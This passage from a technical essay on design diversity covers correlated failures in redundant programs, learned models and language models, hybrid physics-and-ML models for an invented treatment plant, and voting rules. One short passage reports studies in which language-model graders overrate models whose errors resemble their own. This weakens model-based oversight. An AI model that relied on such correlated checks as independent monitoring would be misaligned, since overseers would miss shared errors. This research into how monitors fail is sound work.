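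Most of the faulty programs failed on two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a circle with the triangle's longest side as its diameter would be enough. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the coincident failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake came from a difficult part and resembles the forgotten 180 degrees of 1986. An ambiguity about how to express an angle near a threshold caused some of the other failures.

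Ron and colleagues then tried a majority vote in all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the programs. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the gain comes from protection against the one very bad program, without which the average for a single program would be 173. When a group includes two of the 16 identical programs, they outvote the third member on every input they get wrong.

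All 11 of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed acceptance were free of failures, so a builder who knew this in advance would have used just one of them. The 200 acceptance tests could not have shown this, because all 48 programs passed them. Finding it out took a million tests and a trusted reference program, and a plant has no reference program for unknown unknowns.

### Measuring overlap between learned models

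The builder of a learned model does not write its rules, so they can only vary what goes into training. Fumio Machida and others have applied N-version programming to such models, calling the approach N-version machine learning. Most of the evidence on whether the models' errors differ comes from work on image classifiers and language models.

A common measure is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain why simple agreement won't do. Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs, and err independently, are both right or both wrong on 82% of inputs by chance alone. Error consistency corrects for this:

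k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance, c_exp, is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. k is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With the invented failure rates from the previous section, k is 0.41 for the plant's two learned models and 0.01 for a learned model and the mass balance.

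Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured the share of inputs on which exactly one of two models is right, which equals 1 − c_obs. They compared 82 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They paired a base model, the common network ResNet-50, with models trained in increasingly different ways. Most comparisons included only models with an accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy would not be mistaken for differences between kinds of model.

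The models' errors diverged least when only the random starting weights changed. They diverged more with a change of training settings, then of architecture, then of training objective, and most with a change of training data. The best partner for ResNet-50, which scores 76.5%, was ALIGN, which scores 75.5% and was trained with a different objective on a different and much larger collection of images. Together the two reached 83.4%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also raised one model's score from 82.9% to as much as 86.7% by adding several weaker models, none of which scored above 77.4% alone.

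This success depends partly on the models' confidence. When only one of the two is right, the combination follows the more confident one, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that models with different training tend to be more confident on the images that only they classify correctly. CLIP, another model trained on separately collected data, did better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. The researchers had to rescale all the models' confidence scores to get the best results. At the invented plant, following the more confident model would give the wrong answer on the night of the discharge.

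### Language models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies and differ in architecture. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public HuggingFace leaderboard, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

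This differs from the rate of coincident failures because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. It matters when a second model is used to reveal errors, because two different wrong answers still raise an alarm. The plant's blowers have only two stages, so any two wrong answers are the same and raise no alarm.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models using CAPA, a refined version of error consistency. For every question, CAPA takes the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. It then subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same quality would reach, and rescales the result as k does. Within each of five accuracy bands, they compared only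 models from different developers, so copying within one company could not explain the trend. Question difficulty explained little of it, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. A builder would naturally choose the two best models on the market, but these would tend to have more similar errors than less accurate models.

Buying models from two suppliers does not guarantee that they will make different errors. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and one from the company Writer that often made the same errors. On about 22% of the questions, both models were wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those questions. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

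More recent studies also found that models tend to err together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites values between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from other studies. Because an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction, the difference may partly reflect the choice of questions.

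A model that only checks another model's answers can also miss the mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others and found that it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. In a similar test by Goel and colleagues, all nine grading models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy.

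### What each change buys

Changing only the random seed helps least. At the invented plant, a second network with new starting weights might happen to rely on organic matter instead of ammonium, and its output would then be correct during the factory's discharge, but nothing in the training steers it toward organic matter. Changing the training settings helps only slightly more, judging by the results for image classifiers.

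Changing the architecture seems to have a modest effect. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by 6.6. Average models that shared neither still agreed on about 40% of their common errors, three times the chance level. Goel and colleagues also studied Mamba, a language model design that differs considerably from the usual one, and concluded that such alternatives may not be enough to increase diversity. For hand-written rules, the nearest equivalent is changing the programming language, which made little difference for the coding agents.

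Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues rank the training objective above architecture, but only two of their models differed from the base model in objective and not in data, while 17 differed in architecture. Their ranking of training data is better supported, with 12 models, though the models with the most divergent errors had usually changed the objective as well. A plant builder should probably treat changes to the data and the objective as one measure and spend most of the effort on the data.

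Data from a different source helps. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining networks trained on random subsets of one dataset did no better than training a single network on all of it. For the invented plant, a useful second source would be records from a town with a brewery, where organic matter often rises without a rise in ammonium. A network could not fit those records using ammonium alone, so it would probably have chosen the high stage on the night of the discharge. The plant's operators would need knowledge or luck to pick a town whose sewage varies in the respect that matters.

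None of these experiments varied the sensor or the principle behind the model, so the case for ranking those two changes highest rests on argument. A different sensor is the only change that protects against a bad reading, such as one from the stuck flow meter, and it must measure in a different way. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A model built on another principle, such as the mass balance, does not learn from the records, so it cannot pick up the false shortcut they contain. It can still share a wrong assumption with the learned model, as the programmers of 1986 did with the 180 degrees, because the people who design both models usually have the same idea of what sewage is like.

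The ranking is also much less certain for novel inputs than for familiar ones. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs from the ranges in the specification, the image classifiers sorted photographs into classes they had been built to recognise, and the language models were tested on standard exams. Two models that make different errors on familiar inputs may still fail together on novel ones. The invented works has past records of ordinary inputs only. If it measured k for its two learned models on those records, it would get about 0 and conclude that they fail independently, although k is 0.41 in operation.

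## Pairing a learned model with physical knowledge

A mass balance still holds for sewage unlike any in the training data, so combining one with a learned model is promising. In *Hybrid modelling of water resource recovery facilities*, Schneider, Quaghebeur and colleagues (2022) recommend such combinations. They expect the physical equations to preserve the ability to extrapolate and the learned part to supply relationships that the equations leave out.

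Those omissions matter on ordinary days. Suppose that on some mornings the invented plant receives strong sewage at 200 cubic metres an hour, with 0.52 kg of organic matter and 0.026 kg of ammonium nitrogen per cubic metre. The mass balance gives an oxygen demand of 76 kg an hour, which the low stage can meet. But the bacteria burn about 60% of the organic matter in this sewage, not the 50% that the formula assumes, so the true demand is 86 kg an hour and the plant needs the high stage. The learned model chooses the high stage because its records include hundreds of these mornings. On the night of the factory's discharge, however, the mass balance chooses correctly and the learned model does not.

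### Where the physics ends and the assumptions begin

The formula for oxygen demand hides an assumption about the bacteria, which becomes visible in the full balance for ammonium nitrogen. The amount that accumulates in the tank equals what flows in, minus what flows out and what the bacteria convert:

V × dS/dt = Q × N − Q × S − R

V is the volume of the tank, S is the concentration in the tank and in the water leaving it, and dS/dt is the rate at which S changes. Q and N are still the flow and the incoming concentration. R is the mass that the bacteria convert each hour. Nothing that a factory puts in the sewer can violate this equation, but R has a ceiling that depends on biology:

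R ≤ μ × X × V / Y

Here μ is the maximum growth rate of the ammonium-converting bacteria, X is their concentration, and Y is the mass of new bacteria per kilogram of nitrogen converted.

When the tank is in a steady state and treats the sewage fully, S is close to zero and the balance reduces to R = Q × N. Multiplying this by 4.57 gives the ammonium term of the demand formula, which therefore assumes that the bacteria can convert all the ammonium that arrives.

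On a normal night, 4 kg of ammonium nitrogen arrives each hour. Suppose healthy bacteria can convert up to 6 kg an hour. The load is the same during the factory's discharge, so the assumption holds then too. If the solvent mentioned earlier cuts μ to a quarter on an otherwise normal night, the bacteria convert at most 1.5 kg an hour. Once the tank reaches a steady state, S is (4 − 1.5) / 200 = 0.0125 kg per cubic metre, or 12.5 mg per litre. Both models still select the low stage, but the high stage would not help because the bacteria already have enough air. The operators would have to hold the sewage back, an option neither model includes.

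In this case the law still applies, but one of the parameters is wrong. Treatment plants cannot measure growth rates or yields in real time, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Precise control of water and wastewater treatment systems*, and laboratory analyses cause serious delays. Software can re-estimate some parameters from sensor data instead. Johnson, Yang and colleagues, in *Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin*, describe a program on trial at four plants that adjusts a physical model until it matches the measurements. The program also calculates the strength of the incoming sewage from the air flow and dissolved oxygen. This reduces the number of sensors needed, but the calculation relies on the bacteria being healthy. Poisoned bacteria use less oxygen, so the program would probably underestimate the sewage's strength. It only advises the staff, who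 should not use its estimates when the difference between model and measurements exceeds limits set by its designers.

An equation can also be incomplete. If a tanker emptied waste containing 10 kg of ammonium nitrogen an hour directly into the tank, bypassing the sensors, the true demand would rise from 58 to 104 kg an hour. Mass would still be conserved, but the plant's balance has no term for a second inflow. Both models would estimate a normal night-time demand and choose the low stage.

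The last requirement is accurate sensors. The stuck flow meter described earlier causes errors in both models, but a steady bias can affect the physical model more. A network can learn to compensate for a meter that always reads 10% low, whereas a strict mass balance cannot account for the material the meter missed.

### Ways to join the two models

Engineers have combined learned and physical models since the early 1990s, and their designs differ in how much each part controls the output. The factory discharge example illustrates how these designs behave. The true demand is again 150 kg an hour, the mass balance gives 158, and the version of the learned model that predicts demand directly gives 58.

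The simplest design runs both models side by side. Each receives the inputs x and makes its own prediction, f_phys(x) or g(x), and a separate rule turns the two predictions into a decision. Schneider and colleagues call this a competitive parallel hybrid.

In a cooperative parallel hybrid, the learned model predicts only the error of the physical one:

y = f_phys(x) + g(x)

The builder runs the physical model on past records, subtracts its predictions from the measured values and trains g on the differences. At the invented plant, the difference is 0 on a normal night, when the ammonium reading is 20 mg per litre, and about 10 kg an hour on strong mornings, when the reading is 26. If g continues this straight line down to the discharge's reading of 10, it subtracts 17 and the prediction is 141, which is high enough for the right stage. But nothing in the design keeps g small on a novel input.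 A simple safeguard is to limit the size of g to the largest correction in the records. With a limit of 20, the prediction can't fall below 138.

A serial hybrid puts the learned model inside the physical one, where it supplies a parameter that nobody knows well:

y = f_phys(x, g(x))

At the plant, g could estimate the share of organic matter that the bacteria burn. The share is 0.5 at a reading of 20 and 0.6 at a reading of 26. Extending the same straight line to the reading during the discharge gives a share of 0.33 and a predicted demand of 112. The plant would choose the right stage for any estimated share above 0.22.

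The reverse order, y = g(x, f_phys(x)), gives the physical model's output to the network as an extra input. This protects much less because the output of the mass balance rises and falls with the ammonium load in the plant's records, so a network can fit those records well without using the balance.

Another method adds physics to the training as a penalty:

L = L_data + λ × L_phys

L_data is the usual loss on the records, L_phys measures how far the predictions violate a physical rule, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The rule influences training but is not enforced in operation. If the builder calculates the penalty on past records alone, a network that relies on ammonium incurs only a small penalty, because on those records it nearly agrees with the mass balance. It will still predict 58 during the discharge. But calculating the penalty requires no measured answers, so the builder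 can also apply it to invented combinations of flow, organic matter and ammonium. If some of these have high organic matter and low ammonium, the network will learn to predict roughly 158 for the discharge. This works even if nobody has thought of a food factory, as long as the invented combinations cover the range that includes its discharge.

Physics can also limit the output directly:

y = min(max(g(x), a(x)), b(x))

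Here a(x) and b(x) are the lowest and highest physically plausible demands. Suppose the bacteria always burn between 30% and 70% of the organic matter. On a strong morning the limits are 55 and 97, so the learned model's correct prediction of 86 passes unchanged. During the discharge the lower limit is 102, which replaces the learned model's prediction of 58 and turns on the high stage. The physical limits prevent gross errors while leaving the learned model to make the fine distinctions in ordinary sewage.

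None of these designs would have helped against the solvent, because all of them take their physics from a formula that doesn't contain the growth rate.

### Which designs keep two estimates

Most of these designs select the right blower stage during the discharge, but they differ in what remains to compare against if something else goes wrong.

| Design | Prediction during the discharge (kg an hour) | Separate estimates of the demand |
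|---|---|---|
| Two models side by side | 58 and 158 | Two |
| Learned correction | 141 | One, plus the uncorrected balance |
| Learned parameter in the balance | 112 | One |
| Penalty on past records | 58 | One |
| Penalty on invented mixtures too | about 158 | One |
| Hard limits | 102 | Two, if the software keeps the original output |

Two models running side by side differ by 100 kg an hour during the discharge, which shows that something is wrong. Hard limits preserve this warning if the builder trains the network without them and the software logs every override. If the limits are part of the network during training, the network adapts to them, and the prediction it would have made without them is lost.

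The learned correction is harder to classify. Engineers can still inspect the mass balance, but g only estimates the balance's error from past records, so it can't serve as a check on the balance when a new kind of sewage arrives. The size of the correction is also a poor warning, since the 17 during the discharge is not much larger than the 10 on an ordinary morning with strong sewage.

A penalty on invented mixtures trains the network to match the mass balance on unfamiliar sewage. That gives the right answer here, but if the balance is wrong about some of that sewage, the network will be wrong too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The penalty therefore lowers the network's failure rate on novel inputs but raises the covariance between its failures and those of the balance. A builder who wants both accuracy and a check could use a hybrid for control and run a separate model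 alongside it, as long as that model is not the balance used in the hybrid.

### Floods larger than any in the training data

River forecasting provides the most direct comparison of the three kinds of model outside their training range. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, used records from 531 river basins in the United States. They trained the models only on years when the river stayed below its five-year flood, the flow it reaches once every five years on average, and tested them on years with larger floods.

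The learned model was an LSTM, a neural network for sequential data. The physical model, HBV, treats a basin as a set of connected buckets that fill with rain and drain at rates fitted to that basin. The hybrid was serial, with an LSTM setting the parameters of 16 copies of HBV.

The LSTM did best over the whole test period, with a median score of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The LSTM also had slightly lower errors on floods between the 5-year and the 25-year level. On larger floods, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equally good, and the differences between them were smaller than those caused by changing the random starting weights. All three models had errors of around 60% on the very largest floods.

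The models failed for different reasons, though. An LSTM of this type has a maximum output that depends on its trained weights. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues calculated a limit of 83.9 mm of water a day, and the highest prediction they observed was 78.9 mm. Of the ten basins with the worst errors in a Pacific Northwest group, seven had floods above the limit, so the LSTM could not have predicted those floods correctly, however much rain was in the input. The hybrid and HBV have no such limit, and they did predict higher peaks.

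But the hybrid extrapolated badly in other places. In two basins, it predicted far too little water even though the recorded rain was enough to explain the flood. HBV has no fast route for rain that runs straight off the surface, so the model held back a sudden downpour in its buckets. The network could have compensated by changing a parameter if that parameter had not already reached the limit of its permitted range. In two other basins, more water flowed down the river than the gauges had recorded as rain. The gauges may have been biased, or melting snow may have supplied the rest. Because the hybrid conserves mass, it could not account for water that was missing from its input.

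These results, like earlier work, are evidence against the common belief that learned models can't extrapolate. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) found that an LSTM predicted the flooding from Hurricane Harvey well and did better than a physical model on heavy rain, although neither model was extensively tuned.

However, two features of the 2025 test probably favoured the networks. First, the threshold was different for each basin, but the LSTM and the hybrid learned from all 531 basins at once, so a flow beyond one river's range could lie well within another's. HBV had only the records of a single basin. Second, extreme floods differ from smaller ones mostly in size. Heavy rain still leads to high water, so a network that has learned this from smaller floods can be roughly right about larger ones. The factory's discharge,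 by contrast, broke the link between ammonium and organic matter on which the learned model relied. A test on large floods provides little evidence of how a network performs when such a link breaks.

### Evidence from treatment plants

Hybrids have greatly reduced errors at treatment plants, but mostly in conditions close to those in the training data. In his doctoral thesis, Serrao (2023) added a learned correction to a physical model of the Seine Aval works near Paris. The physical model overestimated the nitrate in the treated water by up to 25%. With a small neural network correcting it, the mean error was 2% on the training data but 8% on the test data. The work did include a real change of conditions, since Serrao calibrated the physical model on winter data and validated it on the following summer, when flows were very low in August. Still, he describes the learned part as especially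 useful for interpolation, or prediction within the range of the data.

*Hybrid Modeling of Wastewater Treatment Plant For Greenhouse Gas Emissions Predictions* (Miraliakbar, Xu and Alston, 2025) reports a larger improvement. Feeding the output of a physical model into an LSTM that predicts emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, reduced the mean squared error from 49.54 to 0.18. But all the data came from a simulated plant with five tanks, and the physical model was a simplified version with two tanks and the same kind of biological equations. The network had to learn the difference between two related programs, which is much easier than learning what a real plant does with sewage that neither program describes.

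Wang and colleagues tested a purely physical model against a learned one. They injected salt solution and alkali into a small stirred tank and described the mixing with a few conservation equations. The equations had 73% less error than formulas that a machine-learning program found in the data. They also worked for three chemicals not used in the fitting, including magnesium sulphate. This is good evidence that the physics of mixing applies to new substances. However, the tank contained no bacteria, and the biology is the part of a treatment plant most likely to change.

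Purely learned simulators of whole plants are also appearing. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents one that lets operators try out changes before making them. Its evaluation covers a single plant and includes no comparison with a calibrated physical model. The paper also warns that the simulator's responses are learned associations that may not reflect cause and effect. At the invented plant, such a simulator might predict that adding organic matter alone changes nothing, because organic matter never rose without ammonium in the records.

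None of these four studies compares a hybrid, a learned model and a physical model on sewage outside the training range. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, argue that scientific principles allow models to extrapolate beyond their training data, but they also call for standard benchmarks to measure progress in extrapolation. Until someone compares all three types of model on real sewage outside the training range, the case for hybrids at treatment plants rests on the physical argument and on results from other fields.

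### An artificial pancreas

The clearest advantage of a hybrid over both its parts comes from medicine. An artificial pancreas measures the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and controls an insulin pump. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) built a safety engine that monitors the controller, forecasts the glucose level up to two hours ahead and replaces the controller's commands if the forecast level is hazardous (above 180 or below 70 mg per decilitre).

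The engine uses physical and medical knowledge in both training and operation. Training penalizes glucose predictions that change faster than a body allows and insulin commands that break medical rules. In operation, a planning program searches for a path back to safe glucose levels and discards steps that exceed set limits, such as a rise of more than 3 mg per decilitre in five minutes. In one of the two patient simulators, these limits raised the share of acceptable paths from 6.4% to 89.4% when the engine worked from short-term predictions.

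Zhou and colleagues simulated 20 patients and introduced faults into the controller, for example by stopping the insulin or shifting the glucose values it used. Of 17,640 runs, each covering about 12.5 hours, 6,545 led to a hazard. They then repeated those runs with different safety engines.

| Safety engine | Knowledge it uses | Hazards mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | Rules in training and planning | 92.8% |
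| Same predictions, no path planning | Rules in training | 88.5% |
| Single learned controller | None | 85.4% |
| KnowSafe's structure without the rules | None | 52.7% |
| Rules alone | Rules | 50.9% |
| Physiological model | Equations for glucose | 21.1% |

The paper's abstract compares KnowSafe with the rules alone and with its own structure without the rules. These comparisons fairly measure what the knowledge contributes, but they omit the single learned controller, which mitigated 85.4% of the hazards without any rules. However, in 11,095 runs that were already safe, that controller intervened needlessly in 96.9% and created a new hazard in 21.3%. KnowSafe intervened needlessly in 5.4% of these runs and created no new hazards. The combination therefore helped most by leaving healthy patients alone, which the percentage of hazards mitigated does not measure.

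The weak results for pure knowledge don't show that physics-based models perform poorly in general. The rules specify whether to give more or less insulin, but not how much. The physiological model forecast only one five-minute step ahead, so it reacted late. A better rule or a longer forecast might have done considerably better.

The experiment does not test unknown unknowns. The researchers trained the networks on three quarters of each patient's runs and tested them on the rest, but all the runs combined the same 14 fault settings with the same few start times, durations and initial glucose levels. No simulated patient ate or exercised. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that learned methods often perform worse on unseen scenarios, and that a change in a patient's physiology would require retraining. Such a change is the counterpart of the poisoned bacteria at the plant, and the 92.8% does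 not measure how well the engine would handle it.

KnowSafe merges rules and data into one set of predictions, so neither can be used to check the other in operation. The engine as a whole is still separate from the insulin controller and can override it, but both depend on the same glucose sensor. Most of the experiments were run on the assumption that this sensor works. Under simulated attacks on the sensor, with the glucose level reconstructed from earlier, trustworthy readings, the share of hazards mitigated fell to 88.7%.

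## Choosing the rule that combines the outputs

During the factory's discharge, the learned model selects the low blower stage and the mass balance selects the high one. The blowers can run at only one stage at a time, so the plant needs a combination rule. For a yes/no decision like this, the choice of rule depends mainly on whether one action is always safe and which of the two possible errors is worse.

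The high stage is close to a safe action, because running it unnecessarily only wastes electricity, while running the low stage by mistake can kill fish. By contrast, emergency braking on a motorway prevents a collision if the obstacle is real but may cause one if it isn't.

| Rule | What the system does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any member objects | Takes the protective action when at least one member selects it | The action is safe and false alarms are cheap |
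| Act only if all agree | Takes the action when every member selects it | The action is itself dangerous, and missing it costs little |
| Majority vote | Follows more than half of the members | Both errors are costly and each member is usually right |
| Weighted vote | Gives reliable members more votes | Error rates are known and stay the same in operation |
| Average or median | Takes the middle of several numbers | Values in between make sense as actions |
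| Most cautious action | Takes the safest of the proposed values | Engineers can rank the values by safety |
| Gate | Picks a member for each input | Some signal shows which member suits the input |

### Votes on yes/no decisions

Suppose three members each miss a necessary action with probability m and signal for an unnecessary one with probability f, all independently. If the system acts whenever any member signals, it misses a necessary action with probability m³ and raises a false alarm with probability close to 3f. If it acts only when all three signal, the probabilities are close to 3m for a miss and f³ for a false alarm. A majority vote misses with probability 3m² − 2m³ and raises a false alarm with probability 3f² − 2f³. With m and f both at 1%, acting on any signal misses one necessary action in a million and raises false alarms in about 3% of cases where no action is needed, while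 a majority vote has a rate of about 0.03% for each error.

Carmakers care about both errors. *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (Driving Vision News) reports the threefold increase in unnecessary braking as a drawback of letting any one of camera, radar and lidar stop the car. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In the paper's simplified design for emergency braking, each of the three sensors has its own channel, and the car brakes if at least two request it, so a single faulty channel can neither prevent nor cause braking.

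In Werling and colleagues' worked example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Adjusted for the small sample, their estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, and a vote among them fails with a calculated probability of 0.000011. To demonstrate that figure by testing the whole car, BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. The hundredfold reduction in testing depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues make this assumption only in a first analysis, and justify it by noting that the sensors work on different principles. But if wet snow hid a pedestrian from two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the vote would fail ten times as often as calculated, and there would be a 90% chance that 1,000 test encounters included no such case.

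The hypothetical plant has only two models, so it cannot use a majority vote, but it has a nearly safe action. The table uses the failure rates from the calculation of coincident failures, on the assumption that each model errs equally often in both directions and independently of the other.

| Rule | High stage missed (ordinary inputs) | High stage missed (novel inputs) | High stage run without need (ordinary inputs) |
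|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the learned model | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| High if either model selects it | 0.005% | 5% | 5.1% |
| High only if both select it | 5.1% | 55% | 0.005% |

Running the high stage whenever either model selects it reduces misses on novel inputs tenfold. In exchange, the high stage runs unnecessarily on ordinary inputs for at most about 440 hours a year, which a town might well accept. Even if the mass balance failed on 50% of novel inputs instead of the assumed 10%, the rule would still halve the misses, provided the two models failed independently on those inputs.

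### When most of the members are wrong

Majority voting makes a decision more reliable only when each model is right more often than not. If three independent models are each wrong with probability 0.6 on some kind of input, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ = 0.648. With five such models, the probability rises to 0.683. Acting when any model flags a problem still helps here, because all three miss it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216.

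A majority vote can also do worse than its best member. Suppose the plant adds a second learned model and takes a majority of three. If each learned model fails on 50% of novel inputs and the mass balance fails on 10%, the vote fails on 30%. That is lower than the rate for either learned model, but three times the rate for the mass balance alone.

On 5 November 2014, a majority of the three sensors measuring the same quantity on an Airbus A321 were faulty and misled its computers. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* identifies the flight as Lufthansa LH1829 from Bilbao to Munich. The computers compared the sensors much as a vote compares the outputs of learned models.

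The sensors were small vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, two of the three vanes, sensors 1 and 2, froze at about 4.5° eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35 °C. The flight-control computers took their values from these two sensors unless either differed too much from the average of all three.

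For several minutes this did no harm. The computers push the nose down when the angle exceeds a limit, but the limit falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At 08:03:52 the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot because the speed display looked odd. By then the limit had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen value, so the computers pushed the nose down although the co-pilot was pulling back on the stick. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

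At 08:04:54, a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. The rejection therefore did not cause the dive, but the check designed to find a faulty sensor had removed the healthy one. The crew had to keep pulling on the stick until 08:59, when they switched off the unit that processed one of the frozen sensors. This left the computers in a mode without the nose-down protection, and the aircraft landed safely with nobody hurt.

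The working sensor was rejected because its reading was the farthest from the average. Suppose the true angle is 1.5° and the two frozen sensors read 4.5°. The average is 3.5°, which is 2° from the working sensor's reading and 1° from the frozen ones. Whatever the true angle, the working sensor's reading is always twice as far from the average as either of the others, so a stricter threshold would only reject it sooner. Using the median would not have helped either, because it would have been 4.5°.

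Acting on any one sensor's warning would not have solved the problem, because pushing the nose down is not a safe action. Airbus told crews to disable the protection by switching off two of the three units if this happened again. EASA, the European regulator, cited the incident in *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive on replacing angle-of-attack sensors.

### Averages, medians and the most cautious value

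If the blowers could run at any rate, the instruction to them could also be a number. Averaging works well when the members' errors are small and scattered, because they partly cancel out, but a single gross error spoils the average. If two models predict an oxygen demand of 58 and 60 kg an hour on a normal night and a broken third model predicts 900, the average is 339, while the median is 60.

But the median, like a majority vote, fails when most members share an error. During the factory's discharge, two learned models predict 58 and 54 kg an hour, and the mass balance predicts 158. The median is 58, far below the true demand of 150. The average is 90, which is also much too low, though it happens to exceed the 80 kg an hour that the low stage can supply.

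Taking the highest prediction gives 158, which supplies enough air. This is the most cautious action at the plant, where more air is nearly always safer than less. On the normal night, the rule would also follow the broken model's 900, so the builder would want to cap the output at a physically plausible maximum. The rule does not apply when engineers cannot rank the actions by safety, as with the angle of an aircraft's nose.

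### Weights from past error rates

Since some members are more reliable than others, it seems natural to give them more votes. Chair and Varshney worked out the best weights for independent yes/no detectors in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986). (This is Pramod Varshney, not the Varshney of the 2019 proposal or the one at IBM.) Let P₁ be the probability that the true answer is yes and P₀ the probability that it is no. Member i misses a true yes with probability m_i and gives a false yes with probability f_i. The system should answer yes if

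ln(P₁/P₀) + sum over members answering yes of ln((1 − m_i)/f_i) − sum over members answering no of ln((1 − f_i)/m_i) > 0.

This is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. Because the members err independently, each answer multiplies the odds of a yes by its own factor, so the logarithms of the factors add. If a member errs with the same probability p in both directions, its weight is ln((1 − p)/p), which is zero for a member that is right half the time.

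At the plant, "yes" means the high stage. On ordinary inputs, the learned model errs once in 1,000 intervals and the mass balance once in 20, so their weights are ln(999) = 6.9 and ln(19) = 2.9. If both stages are equally likely beforehand, the combined output follows the learned model whenever the two disagree. On novel inputs, the learned model errs once in 2 intervals and the mass balance once in 10, so the right weights are 0 and ln(9) = 2.2, and the combined output should always follow the mass balance.

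Fixed weights from past records therefore defeat the purpose of having a second model, because the plant acts exactly as it would without the mass balance. Including novel inputs in the records in their true proportion would not help much. The overall failure rates would be 0.599% for the learned model and 5.05% for the mass balance, giving weights of 5.1 and 2.9, so the plant would still follow the learned model whenever the two disagree. Doing so minimises the average error, since the learned model is right in about nine out of ten disagreements. But the remaining disagreements are mostly the cases that the second model is there to handle.

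Improving the learned model on ordinary inputs makes this worse. If its error rate on them fell to one in 100,000, its weight would rise to 11.5, and it would be even harder to overrule on novel inputs, where it had not improved.

To account for the costs of errors, the builder replaces the zero in the formula with the logarithm of the ratio of the cost of a false yes to the cost of a missed yes. When the learned model selects the low stage and the mass balance selects the high one, the odds are 999 to 19, or about 53 to 1, in favour of the low stage. If a missed high stage costs more than 53 times as much as an unnecessary one, the formula selects the high stage anyway. The formula is then equivalent to running the high stage whenever either model selects it. A builder who knows that the costs are this unequal can use that rule directly, without estimating any weights.

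Maximum-likelihood voting extends the same idea to members that can give many different answers. *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* (Kim, Vouk and McAllister) describes the method, which Leung proposed earlier. If there are r possible answers, and a member that errs is equally likely to give any of the wrong ones, a member with error probability p adds ln((r − 1)(1 − p)/p) to the score of its answer. With only two answers, this is the weight from above. With more answers, agreement is stronger evidence, because two members are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. For example, two members that agree and are each right 80% of the time can overrule one that is right 99% of the time if there are 11 possible answers, but not if there are only two.

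This added strength depends on the members failing independently. The 16 identical programs from the coding-agent experiment would each have added their full weight to the same wrong answer. Even so, when Kim, Vouk and McAllister tested the method on 20 avionics programs that often failed together, it outperformed all the other fault-tolerance methods they tried. The programs' failure rates ranged from under 1% to about 64%, so knowing which ones to trust probably helped a great deal. All the test inputs also came from the same random process, so a program's past record was a good guide to its future performance. With novel inputs, the members' ranking can reverse, as it does at the plant.

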